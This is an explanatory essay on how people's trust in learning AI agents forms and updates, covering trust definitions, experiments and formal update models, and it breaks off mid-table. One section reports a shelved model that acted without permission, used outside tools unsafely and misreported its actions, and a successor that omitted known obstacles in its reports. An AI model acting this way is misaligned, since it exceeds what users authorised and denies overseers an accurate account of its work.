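# Trust in artificial agents that learn, and how to appraise their competence over time

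## Trust, its components and the place of competence

Trust in an artificial agent is a person's attitude that the agent will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Such agents include autopilots, shop robots, programs that sort documents and assistants built on large language models. Psychologists and engineers have studied how this trust forms since the 1980s, when computers began to take over more of the work people did by hand. Much of the automation they studied followed fixed rules. An agent that learns is harder to judge because its skill may change from week to week.

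An accounts clerk's firm uses a software agent to assign incoming invoices to budgets. Last week the agent chose the wrong budget for 18 of 40 invoices. The clerk corrected each one, and the agent has been learning from her corrections. This morning it proposes a budget for a new invoice, which she can either accept or check by spending five minutes looking up the order. If a wrong entry that nobody catches adds fifty minutes to her work at the end of the month, accepting adds, on average, fifty minutes multiplied by the chance that the agent is wrong. Accepting therefore saves time only if that chance is below one in ten. At last week's error rate of 45%, she should check. But the agent may have learned the firm's coding rules since then, in which case checking would waste her time, and she doesn't know its current error rate.

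Psychologists can study how the clerk judges the agent, but this may differ from how she should judge it based on evidence and measurement.

Lee and See proposed the definition of trust given above in *Trust in automation* (2004), after comparing rival definitions from several disciplines. Some researchers had defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to take a risk, and a few as the state of being at risk. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs about an agent shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, meaning what a person does with the agent's output, such as accepting or correcting it. Trust cannot be inferred from reliance alone, since the clerk may trust the agent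 and still check its work because her manager insists, or distrust it and accept everything because two hundred invoices are waiting.

Other terms describe the agent. Competence, which many authors call ability, is what the agent can do on a stated range of tasks at a stated time. Reliability is the share of a stated series of trials that it gets right. The invoice agent got 22 of 40 right last week, so its reliability for that week was 55%. Reliability is evidence of competence, but weak evidence if the trials were few, unusually easy or long ago. Trustworthiness covers all the properties of the agent that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it.

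Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the agent's actual competence. Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes in the agent's capability over time. If the invoice agent has changed since last week and a clerk still treats it the same way, her trust has low temporal specificity. It may have been well calibrated on Friday and badly calibrated by Wednesday because the agent changed and her trust did not.

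### Ability, integrity and benevolence

The most widely used account of what makes someone worthy of trust comes from research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor it. Their model is a loop, which *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) explains for readers who study machines. A person's general propensity to trust affects how trustworthy the other party seems. That perception affects trust, and trust and perceived risk together lead the person to take a chance on the other party or not. The outcome then changes how trustworthy the party seems the next time the person decides. If an agent's skill is changing,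 each outcome is evidence about the agent only at that moment.

The model includes three properties of the trusted party: ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See found a counterpart for each in automation.

| In a person (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman) | In a machine (Lee and See) | What the clerk would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skills and competencies in some domain | Performance: what the automation does and has done | How often does it choose the right budget? |
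| Integrity: keeping to principles that the trustor accepts | Process: how the automation works, and whether its methods suit the situation | How does it choose, and does it keep to the firm's approval rules? |
| Benevolence: good intentions toward the trustor | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether this use falls within their intent | Whose interests did its makers have in mind? |

Ability carries over easily from people to artificial agents. An invoice agent can be good or bad at assigning invoices in much the same sense as a junior accountant, and the clerk can count its errors in the same way. However, Kohn and colleagues add that people bring assumptions to a machine's ability that they do not bring to a colleague's, such as expecting automation to perform close to perfectly.

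Integrity corresponds less closely to Lee and See's process, which concerns whether the algorithms are appropriate and understandable rather than whether someone keeps to a principle. Substituting process for integrity does little harm for an autopilot, but it matters more for an agent that takes a series of actions on general instructions. If the firm allows the invoice agent to propose budgets but not to release payments, the clerk has reason to ask whether the agent stays within that permission and whether its log matches what it did. She would ask similar questions about an employee's integrity, and she can ask them about the agent without assuming that software has a conscience.

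Benevolence is the hardest component to apply to the invoice agent, since the agent wishes the clerk neither well nor ill. Lee and See consider the designer's intent instead. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, but they are less optimistic about the designer. They argue that AI agents, as designed systems, are likely to have goals besides serving their users, such as profit, that serve the people who made them. If the invoice agent's vendor also sold a payment service, and the agent flagged invoices for that service whenever it could, the agent might choose the correct budget every time and still work against the firm. The clerk's doubt would then concern the vendor, and counting the agent's correct budget choices would not resolve it.

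People can also reason from one kind of evidence to another. Lee and See point out that someone who understands how a system works can estimate how well it will perform, and that trust with several bases tends to be sturdier than trust with one. Such reasoning is useful when the agent is learning. The clerk's record of the agent's performance is out of date, but she knows the agent has been learning from her corrections, so she has some reason to expect fewer errors of the kind she corrected.

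### What researchers have varied

Glikson and Woolley reviewed the empirical studies of human trust in AI and concluded that they dealt almost exclusively with competence, especially reliability. Gupta and colleagues, including Woolley, restate that conclusion and extend it to explainable AI, the effort to make systems give reasons for their outputs. They argue that this work affects trust mainly by reinforcing the impression of competence. The smaller body of research on benevolence mostly examines how an agent looks and sounds. These features influence first impressions, and users who start with a good impression typically lose trust when the agent performs worse than they expected.

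*Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, one varying a robot's competence and the other its goodwill. Participants watched one-minute videos of a humanoid service robot at a shell game, in which a player hides an object under one of three shells and shuffles them. In the competence study, with 155 participants, the robot guessed the shell over four rounds, and was right three times for some participants and once for others. In the study of warmth, the psychologists' word for perceived good intentions, 157 participants watched the robot advise a human player. The warm robot sympathised after a loss, gave correct advice and cheered when the player won. The cold robot belittled the player, gave misleading advice and cheered when it led to a loss. The researchers meant the robot to seem to know the right answer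 in both versions, so that only its intentions would differ.

Participants then rated the robot on two scales. The anticipated trust scale, from one to seven, measured whether they would have faith in the robot's solution when unsure of a decision. The attributed trustworthiness scale, from one to five, measured how well they thought words such as "honest" and "truthful" described it. The competent robot scored 3.03 for anticipated trust against 2.10 for the incompetent one, and 3.23 against 2.70 for trustworthiness. Warmth also raised anticipated trust from 2.90 to 3.40 and trustworthiness from 2.22 to 3.37. Competence accounted for 14.5% of the variation in anticipated trust (partial eta squared) and warmth for 3.2%. For trustworthiness, competence accounted for 10.2% and warmth for 29.4%. The researchers also gave the robot a name, a voice and gestures in half of the videos, but this made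 no significant difference to either rating.

So people do respond to a machine's apparent intentions, but these most affect a different judgement from the one that competence most affects. This reading is tentative because the two studies used different manipulations, whose strengths can't be compared directly, and because a scale made of words like "honest" was bound to pick up malice more readily than clumsiness. The cold robot's advice was also bad to follow, whatever its supposed motives, which may explain part of the drop in anticipated trust. Participants watched a video and filled in a questionnaire, a measure with its own limits, and had nothing at stake.

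The competence study also bears on the clerk because its participants judged the robot on only four rounds, which is very little evidence. A robot guessing at random among three shells would get at least three of the four rounds right about one time in nine. Participants nonetheless rated the robot with three hits at 4.18 for competence on a seven-point scale, and the robot with one hit at 2.90. Christoforakos and colleagues did not set out to test whether that gap was justified, and they gave participants no chance to revise their ratings.

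### Trust and reliance in philosophy

Some philosophers would say that this whole literature is about reliance, not trust. Annette Baier separated the two in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People can rely on the predictable habits of others who care nothing for them, but to trust someone, on her account, is to depend on their goodwill. A person whose trust fails can therefore feel betrayed, whereas one who merely relied is disappointed. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* (Plebe, 2026) surveys how later philosophers have developed both strands, and distinguishes accounts on which trust involves assumptions about the other party's motives from accounts that centre on the sense of betrayal.

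On either strand, an invoice agent seems the wrong sort of thing to trust. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) draws this conclusion about AI in general. An AI system has no emotions and cannot be held responsible for what it does, so in his view people who say they trust one are describing reliance. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, accept both premises but observe that people perceive AI much as they perceive social beings and often see it as worthy of trust. That observation alone does not answer Ryan, who could say that these people are confused, as are people who shout at printers.

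A better reply concedes that one kind of trust includes a moral claim on the other party, and that machines do not fit it. But the clerk still has an attitude toward the agent's next proposal, separate from her behaviour, before she responds to it. This attitude can be too high or too low for the agent's competence, it changes with experience, and it helps to explain what she does. Calling it confidence instead of trust would not change any question about its calibration. Plebe takes a similar approach in studying how language models delegate tasks to other agents. She isolates a functional core of trust, the decision to rely on another agent under uncertainty, and leaves open whether the models have mental states.

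The drawback of this concession is that the account of the machine no longer includes benevolence in the original sense. The clerk can then use Baier's distinction to decide where to direct a complaint. If the agent steers invoices toward its vendor's payment service, she has a grievance against the vendor.

### When skill improves and restraint does not

A recent case from OpenAI suggests that the components of trust are distinct qualities, and that it is unsafe to study competence alone. On 28 September 2026 the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had meant to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, internal tests had found the model more capable of completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could continue a task without asking permission, and in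 some cases turn to outside tools or services even where doing so could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, ability had gone up and something close to integrity had gone down. Jain's remarks also suggest why the two might conflict. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls model laziness, the habit of stopping before a task is complete, and the new model did so less often. But the persistence that helps an agent finish a task may also lead it to take actions nobody told it to take. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope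 with letting it push through obstacles.

Greater skill does not always come with less restraint. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when that earlier model was released the same month, reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so at a rate of 48%, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Skill and restraint had therefore improved together, at least on one test that the developer designed and ran itself. Within weeks, however, the next version in the same line showed less restraint.

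OpenAI later released a successor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as meant to be the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests, is dated 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's summary, which states that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A user who saw only that the finished spreadsheets had improved would have no reason to suspect this, and might well check the reports less even though they had become less complete.

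### Four ways in which competence changes

An agent's competence can change in more than one way. The invoice agent learns on the job in the sense researchers usually mean, with feedback from its own work altering its parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds. Kohn and colleagues cite a definition of autonomy under which an autonomous system is one that learns and permanently changes its functional capacities as it receives information from its operation. Such change tends to be gradual and hard to see from outside. It can also make the agent better or worse, because an agent that learns from the clerk's corrections will learn her mistakes too. Her record of its results never becomes worthless all at once, but older entries gradually become weaker evidence of its current competence.

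An update by the developer is more abrupt. If the vendor replaces the model behind the invoice agent overnight, a record that was good evidence the day before now describes a different system. The clerk may not know when the change happened, although the vendor does.

Accumulated memory can change what an agent is able to do while its parameters stay the same. The agent keeps notes, past cases or a history of corrections, and consults them when a new task arrives. In Plebe's simulations, for example, language models decided whether to entrust tasks to particular agents and received feedback about them. Access to a task-specific memory helped the models use evidence about those agents' trustworthiness, and their delegation improved. Competence of this kind depends on both the model and its memory, so clearing the memory removes the improvement. The clerk's copy may handle her suppliers well,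 while an identical model at another firm starts without that memory.

Finally, the agent's environment can change so that what it learned no longer applies. The firm reorganises its departments, or a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the agent keeps applying what it learned last year. The agent has not changed, but it is now less competent at its work. Lee and See allow for this by including, under temporal specificity, how people should adjust their trust when a change of context affects what the automation can do. No vendor will announce such a change, since it happened at the clerk's own firm, and she may be better placed to see it coming.

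If the agent misplaces three invoices in one afternoon, the clerk cannot tell from the errors alone whether it learned something wrong from her, the vendor swapped the model, its memory contains an outdated note, or the invoices are of a new kind. She needs to know the cause to choose the right remedy, since deleting an outdated note would not fix a problem caused by a new model.

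## How trust changes from one outcome to the next

If an agent misplaces three invoices in an afternoon, the clerk who works with it probably trusts it less than she did at lunch. The size of the drop depends on what she expected of the agent and how heavily she weighs the three errors against everything she saw before. Her trust may also fall without changing what she does with the agent's next proposal.

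### Expectations before the first outcome

People who know nothing about a machine's record commonly assume that it is perfect, according to an older view that *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* repeats. Psychologists call this assumption the perfect automation schema. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the idea came from the observation that users with a stronger schema lost more trust when automation made errors. Later researchers divided the schema into high expectations and all-or-none beliefs, which hold that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. The two were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none beliefs predicted how far trust fell after errors.

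Experiments with AI have cast doubt on the perfect automation schema, the idea that people initially expect automation to be perfect. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues gave participants a simulated medical X-ray task with support described as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and perceived reliability followed the same order. The experiments in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* began with a recent real-life use of AI, and they did not support the schema either.

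These results concern how people rank an AI against other advisers, whereas Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, estimated people's starting level of trust. In their experiment, an AI attached a confidence score to each of its answers. When it reported 50% confidence, participants initially behaved as if it would be right about 65% of the time. They gave it the benefit of the doubt but were far from assuming it could not fail.

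One older finding still seems to support the schema. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, and suggests that they give errors too much weight because they expect flawless performance. But someone who never expected machines to be perfect could also give errors too much weight. A formal model can separate the two explanations because it represents the starting expectation and the effect of each failure as separate quantities.

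### Two rules for revising trust

The simplest rule moves trust some fraction of the way toward the latest outcome:

new trust = old trust + k × (outcome − old trust)

Trust runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each outcome moves trust toward that value by a fraction k of the gap between them, where k is between 0 and 1. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning. If trust is 0.5 and k is 0.2, a success raises trust to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.4. More surprising outcomes change trust more. With the same k and a trust of 0.9, a success adds only 0.02, whereas a failure takes away 0.18.

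Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a different rule. They represent trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two running counts, α for successes and β for failures. Each success adds a weight wˢ to α and each failure adds a weight wᶠ to β. The predicted trust is the success count's share of the total:

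trust = α / (α + β)

The counts start above zero. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams of several people and several robots, treats the starting counts as experience that a person brings to the first interaction. They therefore represent both how high the person's expectation is and how firm it is. Suppose one clerk starts with counts of 9 and 1, and another with 90 and 10. Both trust the agent at 0.9, but with weights of 1, a single failure lowers the first clerk's trust to 0.82 and the second's only to 0.89.

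The two rules are more alike than they look. If successes and failures have the same weight w, a little algebra turns the Beta model into

new trust = old trust + [w / (α + β + w)] × (outcome − old trust)

This is the error-correction rule with a k that shrinks as the counts grow. If both counts start at 1 and each outcome adds 1 to one of them, k is one third for the first outcome and one twelfth for the tenth. Under the Beta model, the same error therefore changes a person's trust less as she gains experience, whereas under the error-correction rule with a fixed k, it changes her trust as much on the thousandth invoice as on the first.

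Suppose an agent fails five times and then succeeds five times, or the reverse. In the table, trust starts at 0.5, k is 0.2, and both Beta counts start at 1.

| Rule | Order of outcomes | Trust after five | Trust after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Failures, then successes | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Error correction | Successes, then failures | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Beta, equal weights | Failures, then successes | 0.14 | 0.50 |
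| Beta, equal weights | Successes, then failures | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Beta, failures count double | Failures, then successes | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Beta, failures count double | Successes, then failures | 0.86 | 0.35 |

The agent succeeded in five out of ten trials in every row. The error-correction rule gives more weight to recent outcomes. The last five account for about 67% of the weight in the final value, the first five for 22%, and the starting trust for the remaining 11%. Order doesn't affect the result of the Beta model, since adding the same numbers in a different sequence gives the same total. Doubling the weight of failures lowers that result, but order still has no effect.

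The better rule depends on the agent. If its reliability is constant, the order of its results carries no information, and the Beta model with equal weights makes full use of the record. If the agent is learning, five failures followed by five successes is a much better sign than the reverse. Suppose that the clerk ended last week with a trust of 0.55, close to the agent's 22 correct budgets out of 40, and that this week it gets ten in a row right. Error correction with k at 0.2 raises her trust to 0.95, above the 0.9 at which accepting a proposal unchecked becomes worthwhile. The Beta model, which includes last week's results in its counts, raises it only to 0.63, so she keeps checking. But error correction also reacts strongly to a single mistake. One more would lower her trust to 0.76, and she would go back to checking until the agent had got four more right.

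A person who gives failures extra weight also ends up in the wrong place however long she watches. Guo and Yang show that if an agent's reliability is constant at r, trust in their model settles at

r × wˢ / [r × wˢ + (1 − r) × wᶠ]

If failures count double, trust in an agent that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.82, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.54. This double weighting is enough to produce the underestimates of imperfect automation that some researchers attribute to a belief in perfection. The formula for these settled values does not include the starting counts, so what the person first expected makes no difference over a long enough record.

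Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones and rated their trust after every trial. The drones flagged possible threats in images with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%. For each person, Guo and Yang fitted the model using the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and then predicted the person's remaining ratings. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models, which they had adapted to use only the drones' performance. They think their Beta model did better partly because most people's trust changed a lot early on and then settled down, as it would if k were shrinking.

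Not everyone behaved this way. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three groups: Bayesian decision makers, whose trust followed the model; oscillators, whose trust kept swinging; and disbelievers, whose trust stayed low however well the drones performed. Since each person's drones had constant reliability, it was sensible for trust to settle. The experiment can't show whether the same people's trust would have settled with an agent that was improving.

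### Why failures move trust more than successes

Researchers have long reported that people lose trust faster than they gain it. Participants in an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992) ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over three days, and a pump developed faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Because faults were rare, the experiment could not show how people respond when failures are routine.

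Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, used an automated aid that failed often. It was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was right. The 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then did 40 trials of a memory test in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. On each trial they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then marked their trust in the aid on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

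| Participant's own answer | Aid's recommendation | Participant's final answer | Mean change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Where only the aid's recommendation differed, a failure moved trust about three times as far as a success. Yang and colleagues count this as evidence that failures have a stronger effect. That is accurate as a description of how trust changed, but it is weaker evidence that people are biased against failure. Under the error-correction rule with a single k for both outcomes, a person whose trust is 75 out of 100 would show the same pattern, because her trust can fall three times as far as it can rise. Average trust at the end of the experiment was 57, 74 and 82 in the three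 groups, so much of the asymmetry may reflect that the aid was usually right and people had come to expect it to be. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, Cooper, Lim and colleagues (2025) also found that changes in trust depended on what users had expected, in a task where people tried to spot deepfakes with an AI's advice.

This arithmetic probably does not explain all of the asymmetry. If it did, the asymmetry should have been noticeably smaller in the group with the least reliable aid, where trust ended lowest, but Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on the size of the adjustments. Guo and Yang's fitted weights are better evidence, because their model already allows for how far trust has to fall, and the weight for failures was still larger than the weight for successes for most of their participants.

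The table also shows that people judged the same mistake differently depending on the outcome. When participants had the right answer and the aid contradicted them, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they ended up wrong but by only 3.7 if they stuck to their own answer. If the clerk reacts this way, she will lose less trust in the agent over a wrong budget that she catches in time than over one that makes her lose fifty minutes at the end of the month, although both are equally good evidence of what the agent can do.

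Participants also gave the aid more credit for being right when they had been wrong themselves (1.9 points against 1.2). Yang and colleagues treat this as another bias, a contrast effect. It may be less of a mistake in ordinary work, because an invoice that baffles the clerk is probably hard, and a correct answer to a hard case is better evidence of the agent's skill than a correct answer to an easy one.

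### Recovery after a failure

The Beta model gives a simple answer to how long a failure takes to repair. The number of successes needed to bring trust back to where it was is

(α / β) × (wᶠ / wˢ)

At a trust of 0.8, the success count is four times the failure count, so it takes four successes to offset one failure if the weights are equal, and eight if failures count double. At 0.9 it takes nine and eighteen. The better an agent's record, the more successes it takes to offset a failure, which is another reason trust is slow to rebuild even when no one holds a grudge. Error correction with k at 0.2 takes fewer successes, three at a trust of 0.8 and five at 0.9.

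Rieger and colleagues directly observed trust recovering. In their X-ray task, the support was perfect at first, then made errors, then was perfect again. Trust formed, fell and recovered in what participants said, what they did and how reliable they thought the support was. Participants forgave the AI about as readily as they forgave the human expert or the novice. If people held machines to a standard of perfection, we would expect them to forgive the AI less.

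Participants in these experiments saw the agent's work whether or not they trusted it, but the clerk may not. If three errors lead her to switch the agent off, she will see no further successes, and her trust will stay where it was when she stopped. If she accepts every proposal unchecked, she will see no outcomes until the month-end accounts. How much she relies on the agent therefore affects what evidence she gets. Too little trust can last longer than too much, because once she stops using the agent, she no longer sees the successes that could restore her trust.

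### Judging an answer before the outcome is known

Both rules update trust only after the outcome, but people often have an opinion before then. Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) studied this with a simulated stock market in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*. They analysed data from 25 people, who lay in a brain scanner and bet for or against advisers predicting whether an asset would rise or fall. Each bet won or lost a dollar. Four advisers appeared as photographs of people and four as abstract patterns that stood for computer algorithms. Each adviser had a fixed chance of being right, which participants had to work out. On other trials, participants predicted the asset themselves.

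Boorman and colleagues compared several models of how participants judged the advisers. In the best-fitting model, participants revised their opinion of an adviser twice on each trial, first on seeing the prediction, depending on whether they agreed with it, and again on learning whether it was right. Only the second revision was useful in this experiment, because an adviser's chance of being right was unrelated to the participant's opinion of the asset. Boorman and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed the advisers were following the market much as they themselves were.

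This model used Bayesian updating, as the Beta model does, and it fitted better than versions based on reinforcement learning, the family that includes the error-correction rule. This is some evidence that people accumulate a record of outcomes instead of just following the latest one. But recent outcomes still affected participants' bets more than older ones did. The advisers' ability also never changed, so the experiment gave participants no reason to discount older outcomes.

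Human and algorithmic advisers with the same record also earned different reputations, even though they differed only in image and description. Participants gave human advisers substantial credit for correct predictions they had agreed with and almost none for correct predictions they had disagreed with. For algorithms, agreement made little difference to the credit for being right. According to the analysis of participants' bets, agreement reduced the penalty for wrong predictions for both kinds of adviser, but more so for algorithms. These details need replication, because the study had only 25 participants and some effects only just reached statistical significance.

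The clerk often has to judge the agent's work on sight alone. If a proposed budget looks plausible, she thinks slightly better of the agent, perhaps without ever learning whether the budget was right. This is reasonable if she knows the coding rules well, but otherwise she'll trust an agent that shares her misconceptions, as an agent that has been learning from her corrections quite likely does.

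### Learning what a confidence score means

Many AI systems report a confidence score with each answer, so people can trust some answers more than others. But the scores may be wrong. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues point out in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* that language systems are often confidently mistaken, which undermines users' trust. Li and Steyvers tested in an experiment whether people can learn to correct for inaccurate scores.

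In one experiment, 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second and then saw which colour an AI had judged most numerous, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They decided whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Unknown to them, the numbers of dots were equal, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every condition, so a person with a single overall level of trust could do no better than chance. The scores were accurate for one group, too high for another, too low for a third, and reversed for the last, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

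| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Most people adapted within 50 trials, or about nine minutes, to scores that were consistently too high or too low. Reversed scores were much harder to adapt to. Of the participants who saw them, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

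Li and Steyvers explain the learning with an extended error-correction rule. Their model gives each person a baseline trust b and a sensitivity w to the AI's confidence, and converts the reported confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

log[v / (1 − v)] = b + w × log[c / (1 − c)]

After each trial, the error (the outcome minus v) adjusts both b and w. In the group whose confidence scores were too high, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 while w rose to nearly 3. At the start, these participants took a reported confidence of 60% to mean about a 70% chance of being right, but by the end they took it to mean only about a one in three chance. They had learned to distrust the machine's moderately confident answers while still believing its most confident ones.

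With reversed scores, w has to become negative. The people who managed this reached about −2.2 on average. The others ended near zero, which means they had stopped paying attention to the score without realizing that it was informative. After the AI's errors, the successful learners adjusted their sensitivity about thirty times as fast as the others.

In the same experiment, failures did not always change trust more than successes did. Li and Steyvers estimated separate learning rates for the AI's correct and incorrect answers. When the AI was overconfident, its errors changed baseline trust more than its successes did (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). When it was underconfident, its successes changed baseline trust far more (0.51 against 0.14). People seem to have learned most from whichever outcome was more informative. That is often a failure, since most systems are right most of the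 time and many overstate their confidence, so a stronger response to failures need not reflect a fixed human aversion to error.

All this depended on immediate feedback on every answer and on confidence scores whose meaning stayed the same for all 50 trials. The clerk would have to learn from delayed and patchy feedback. If an update changed how the agent's confidence related to its accuracy, what she had learned about its scores could mislead her.

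### From a changed belief to a changed decision

If an agent does better than someone expected but her behaviour toward it stays the same, she may not have updated her belief, may have updated it too little, or may have updated it without changing what she does. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, argue that researchers should distinguish these possibilities, because an average over many people and trials mixes them.

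*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The original analysis found that beliefs moved in the right direction, but at only about half the rate of Bayesian updating. The same researchers later reanalysed the experiment.

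Over all 7,200 trials, reported beliefs moved 0.49 points for every point of movement in the Bayesian benchmark, but the reanalysis showed that few people were updating at half speed. The reported belief did not change at all after 67.3% of trials, and among the reports that did move, the figure was 0.95. Biswas and colleagues warn that this does not prove people are nearly ideal learners once they start learning, because selecting only the reports that moved is bound to raise the figure. People were more likely to change their answer when there was a larger gap between what they believed and what the AI did. They were also somewhat more likely to change it after a failure than after a success, even allowing for the size of the gap.

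A person's belief can change without changing the number she reports. If her starting belief of 70% carries as much weight as ten earlier observations, the value Biswas and colleagues used when they could not estimate it, one success should raise it to 72.7%. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she will still report 70. Rounding should matter less as evidence builds up, however, and people whose reports never changed in all 30 trials finished further from the AI's actual accuracy than people whose reports did (an average error of 29.5 points against 21.1). The results they saw were not less surprising, so at least some of them were probably failing to learn.

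The remaining possibility is that belief changes while reliance does not, which is easier to understand if people have a threshold. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* separates how accurate a person expects an algorithm to be from how accurate it must be before she will follow it. The clerk's threshold is 90%, given the cost of checking and the cost of an error. If her estimate of the agent's accuracy rises from 55% to 80%, she has learned a great deal but should still check every invoice. A researcher who recorded only her decisions would wrongly conclude that she had ignored the agent's improvement.

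Unchanged reliance is a fault only when a person's belief has crossed the threshold but their behaviour hasn't changed. Biswas and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. In their original experiment, people's decisions to use the AI depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was, though people with more confidence in themselves used it less. In a simulated drone task, Kaneko and Yamada (2024, *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*) likewise found that people delegated more when they thought the AI was more likely to succeed.

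The right help for the clerk depends on whether her opinion of the agent has changed. If individual results don't change it, Biswas and colleagues suggest that a cumulative summary might, such as a running count of how many budgets the agent got right this week. If her opinion has changed but her habits haven't, more figures are unlikely to help. A rule about which proposals she can safely accept without checking would help more.

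## The limits of studies that use agents with fixed skills

Most experiments on trust in automation use an agent whose reliability stays the same throughout. In the standard design, researchers set an aid to be right on, say, 80% of trials, give participants a simple task, and ask them at the end how much they trust the aid. Yang and colleagues call this the snapshot view of trust. Its weakness is that two people can give the same final rating even if one has been gaining trust and the other losing it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a common variant in which researchers vary how trustworthy a tool is and measure how much people rely on it.

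Snapshot studies have linked trust to more than two dozen factors, including age, culture and how many tasks a person is doing at once. They have consistently shown that people trust automation more when it is more reliable. Yang and colleagues found the same in their picture-memory experiment, which kept each aid's reliability constant and added two questionnaires at the end.

| Aid's reliability | Slider after the last trial | Questionnaire adapted from Jian and colleagues | Questionnaire adapted from Muir and Moray |
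|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56.6 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 80% | 73.8 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| 90% | 81.6 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

All three measures rise with reliability, but by different amounts at each step. Between 70% and 80%, the slider rises 17 points and the questionnaires only three or four. Between 80% and 90%, the questionnaires rise more than the slider. Some of this may be chance, since the 75 participants were split into three groups. Still, a researcher who used only one measure could have reached a different conclusion about how sensitive people are to a modest difference in skill.

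### Tracking, noticing and forecasting

Suppose an invoice agent gets 45 of 60 invoices right. It might have been 75% reliable throughout, or its reliability might have risen from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, with ten invoices at each level. The clerk might average the whole record, as in the Beta model with equal weights, or give recent outcomes more weight, as in the error-correction rule with k at 0.2. If her trust starts at 0.5 and both Beta counts start at 1, her final trust averages the following levels.

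| Agent | Clerk who averages | Clerk who follows recent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 75% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Rising from 50% to 100% | 0.74 | 0.99 |

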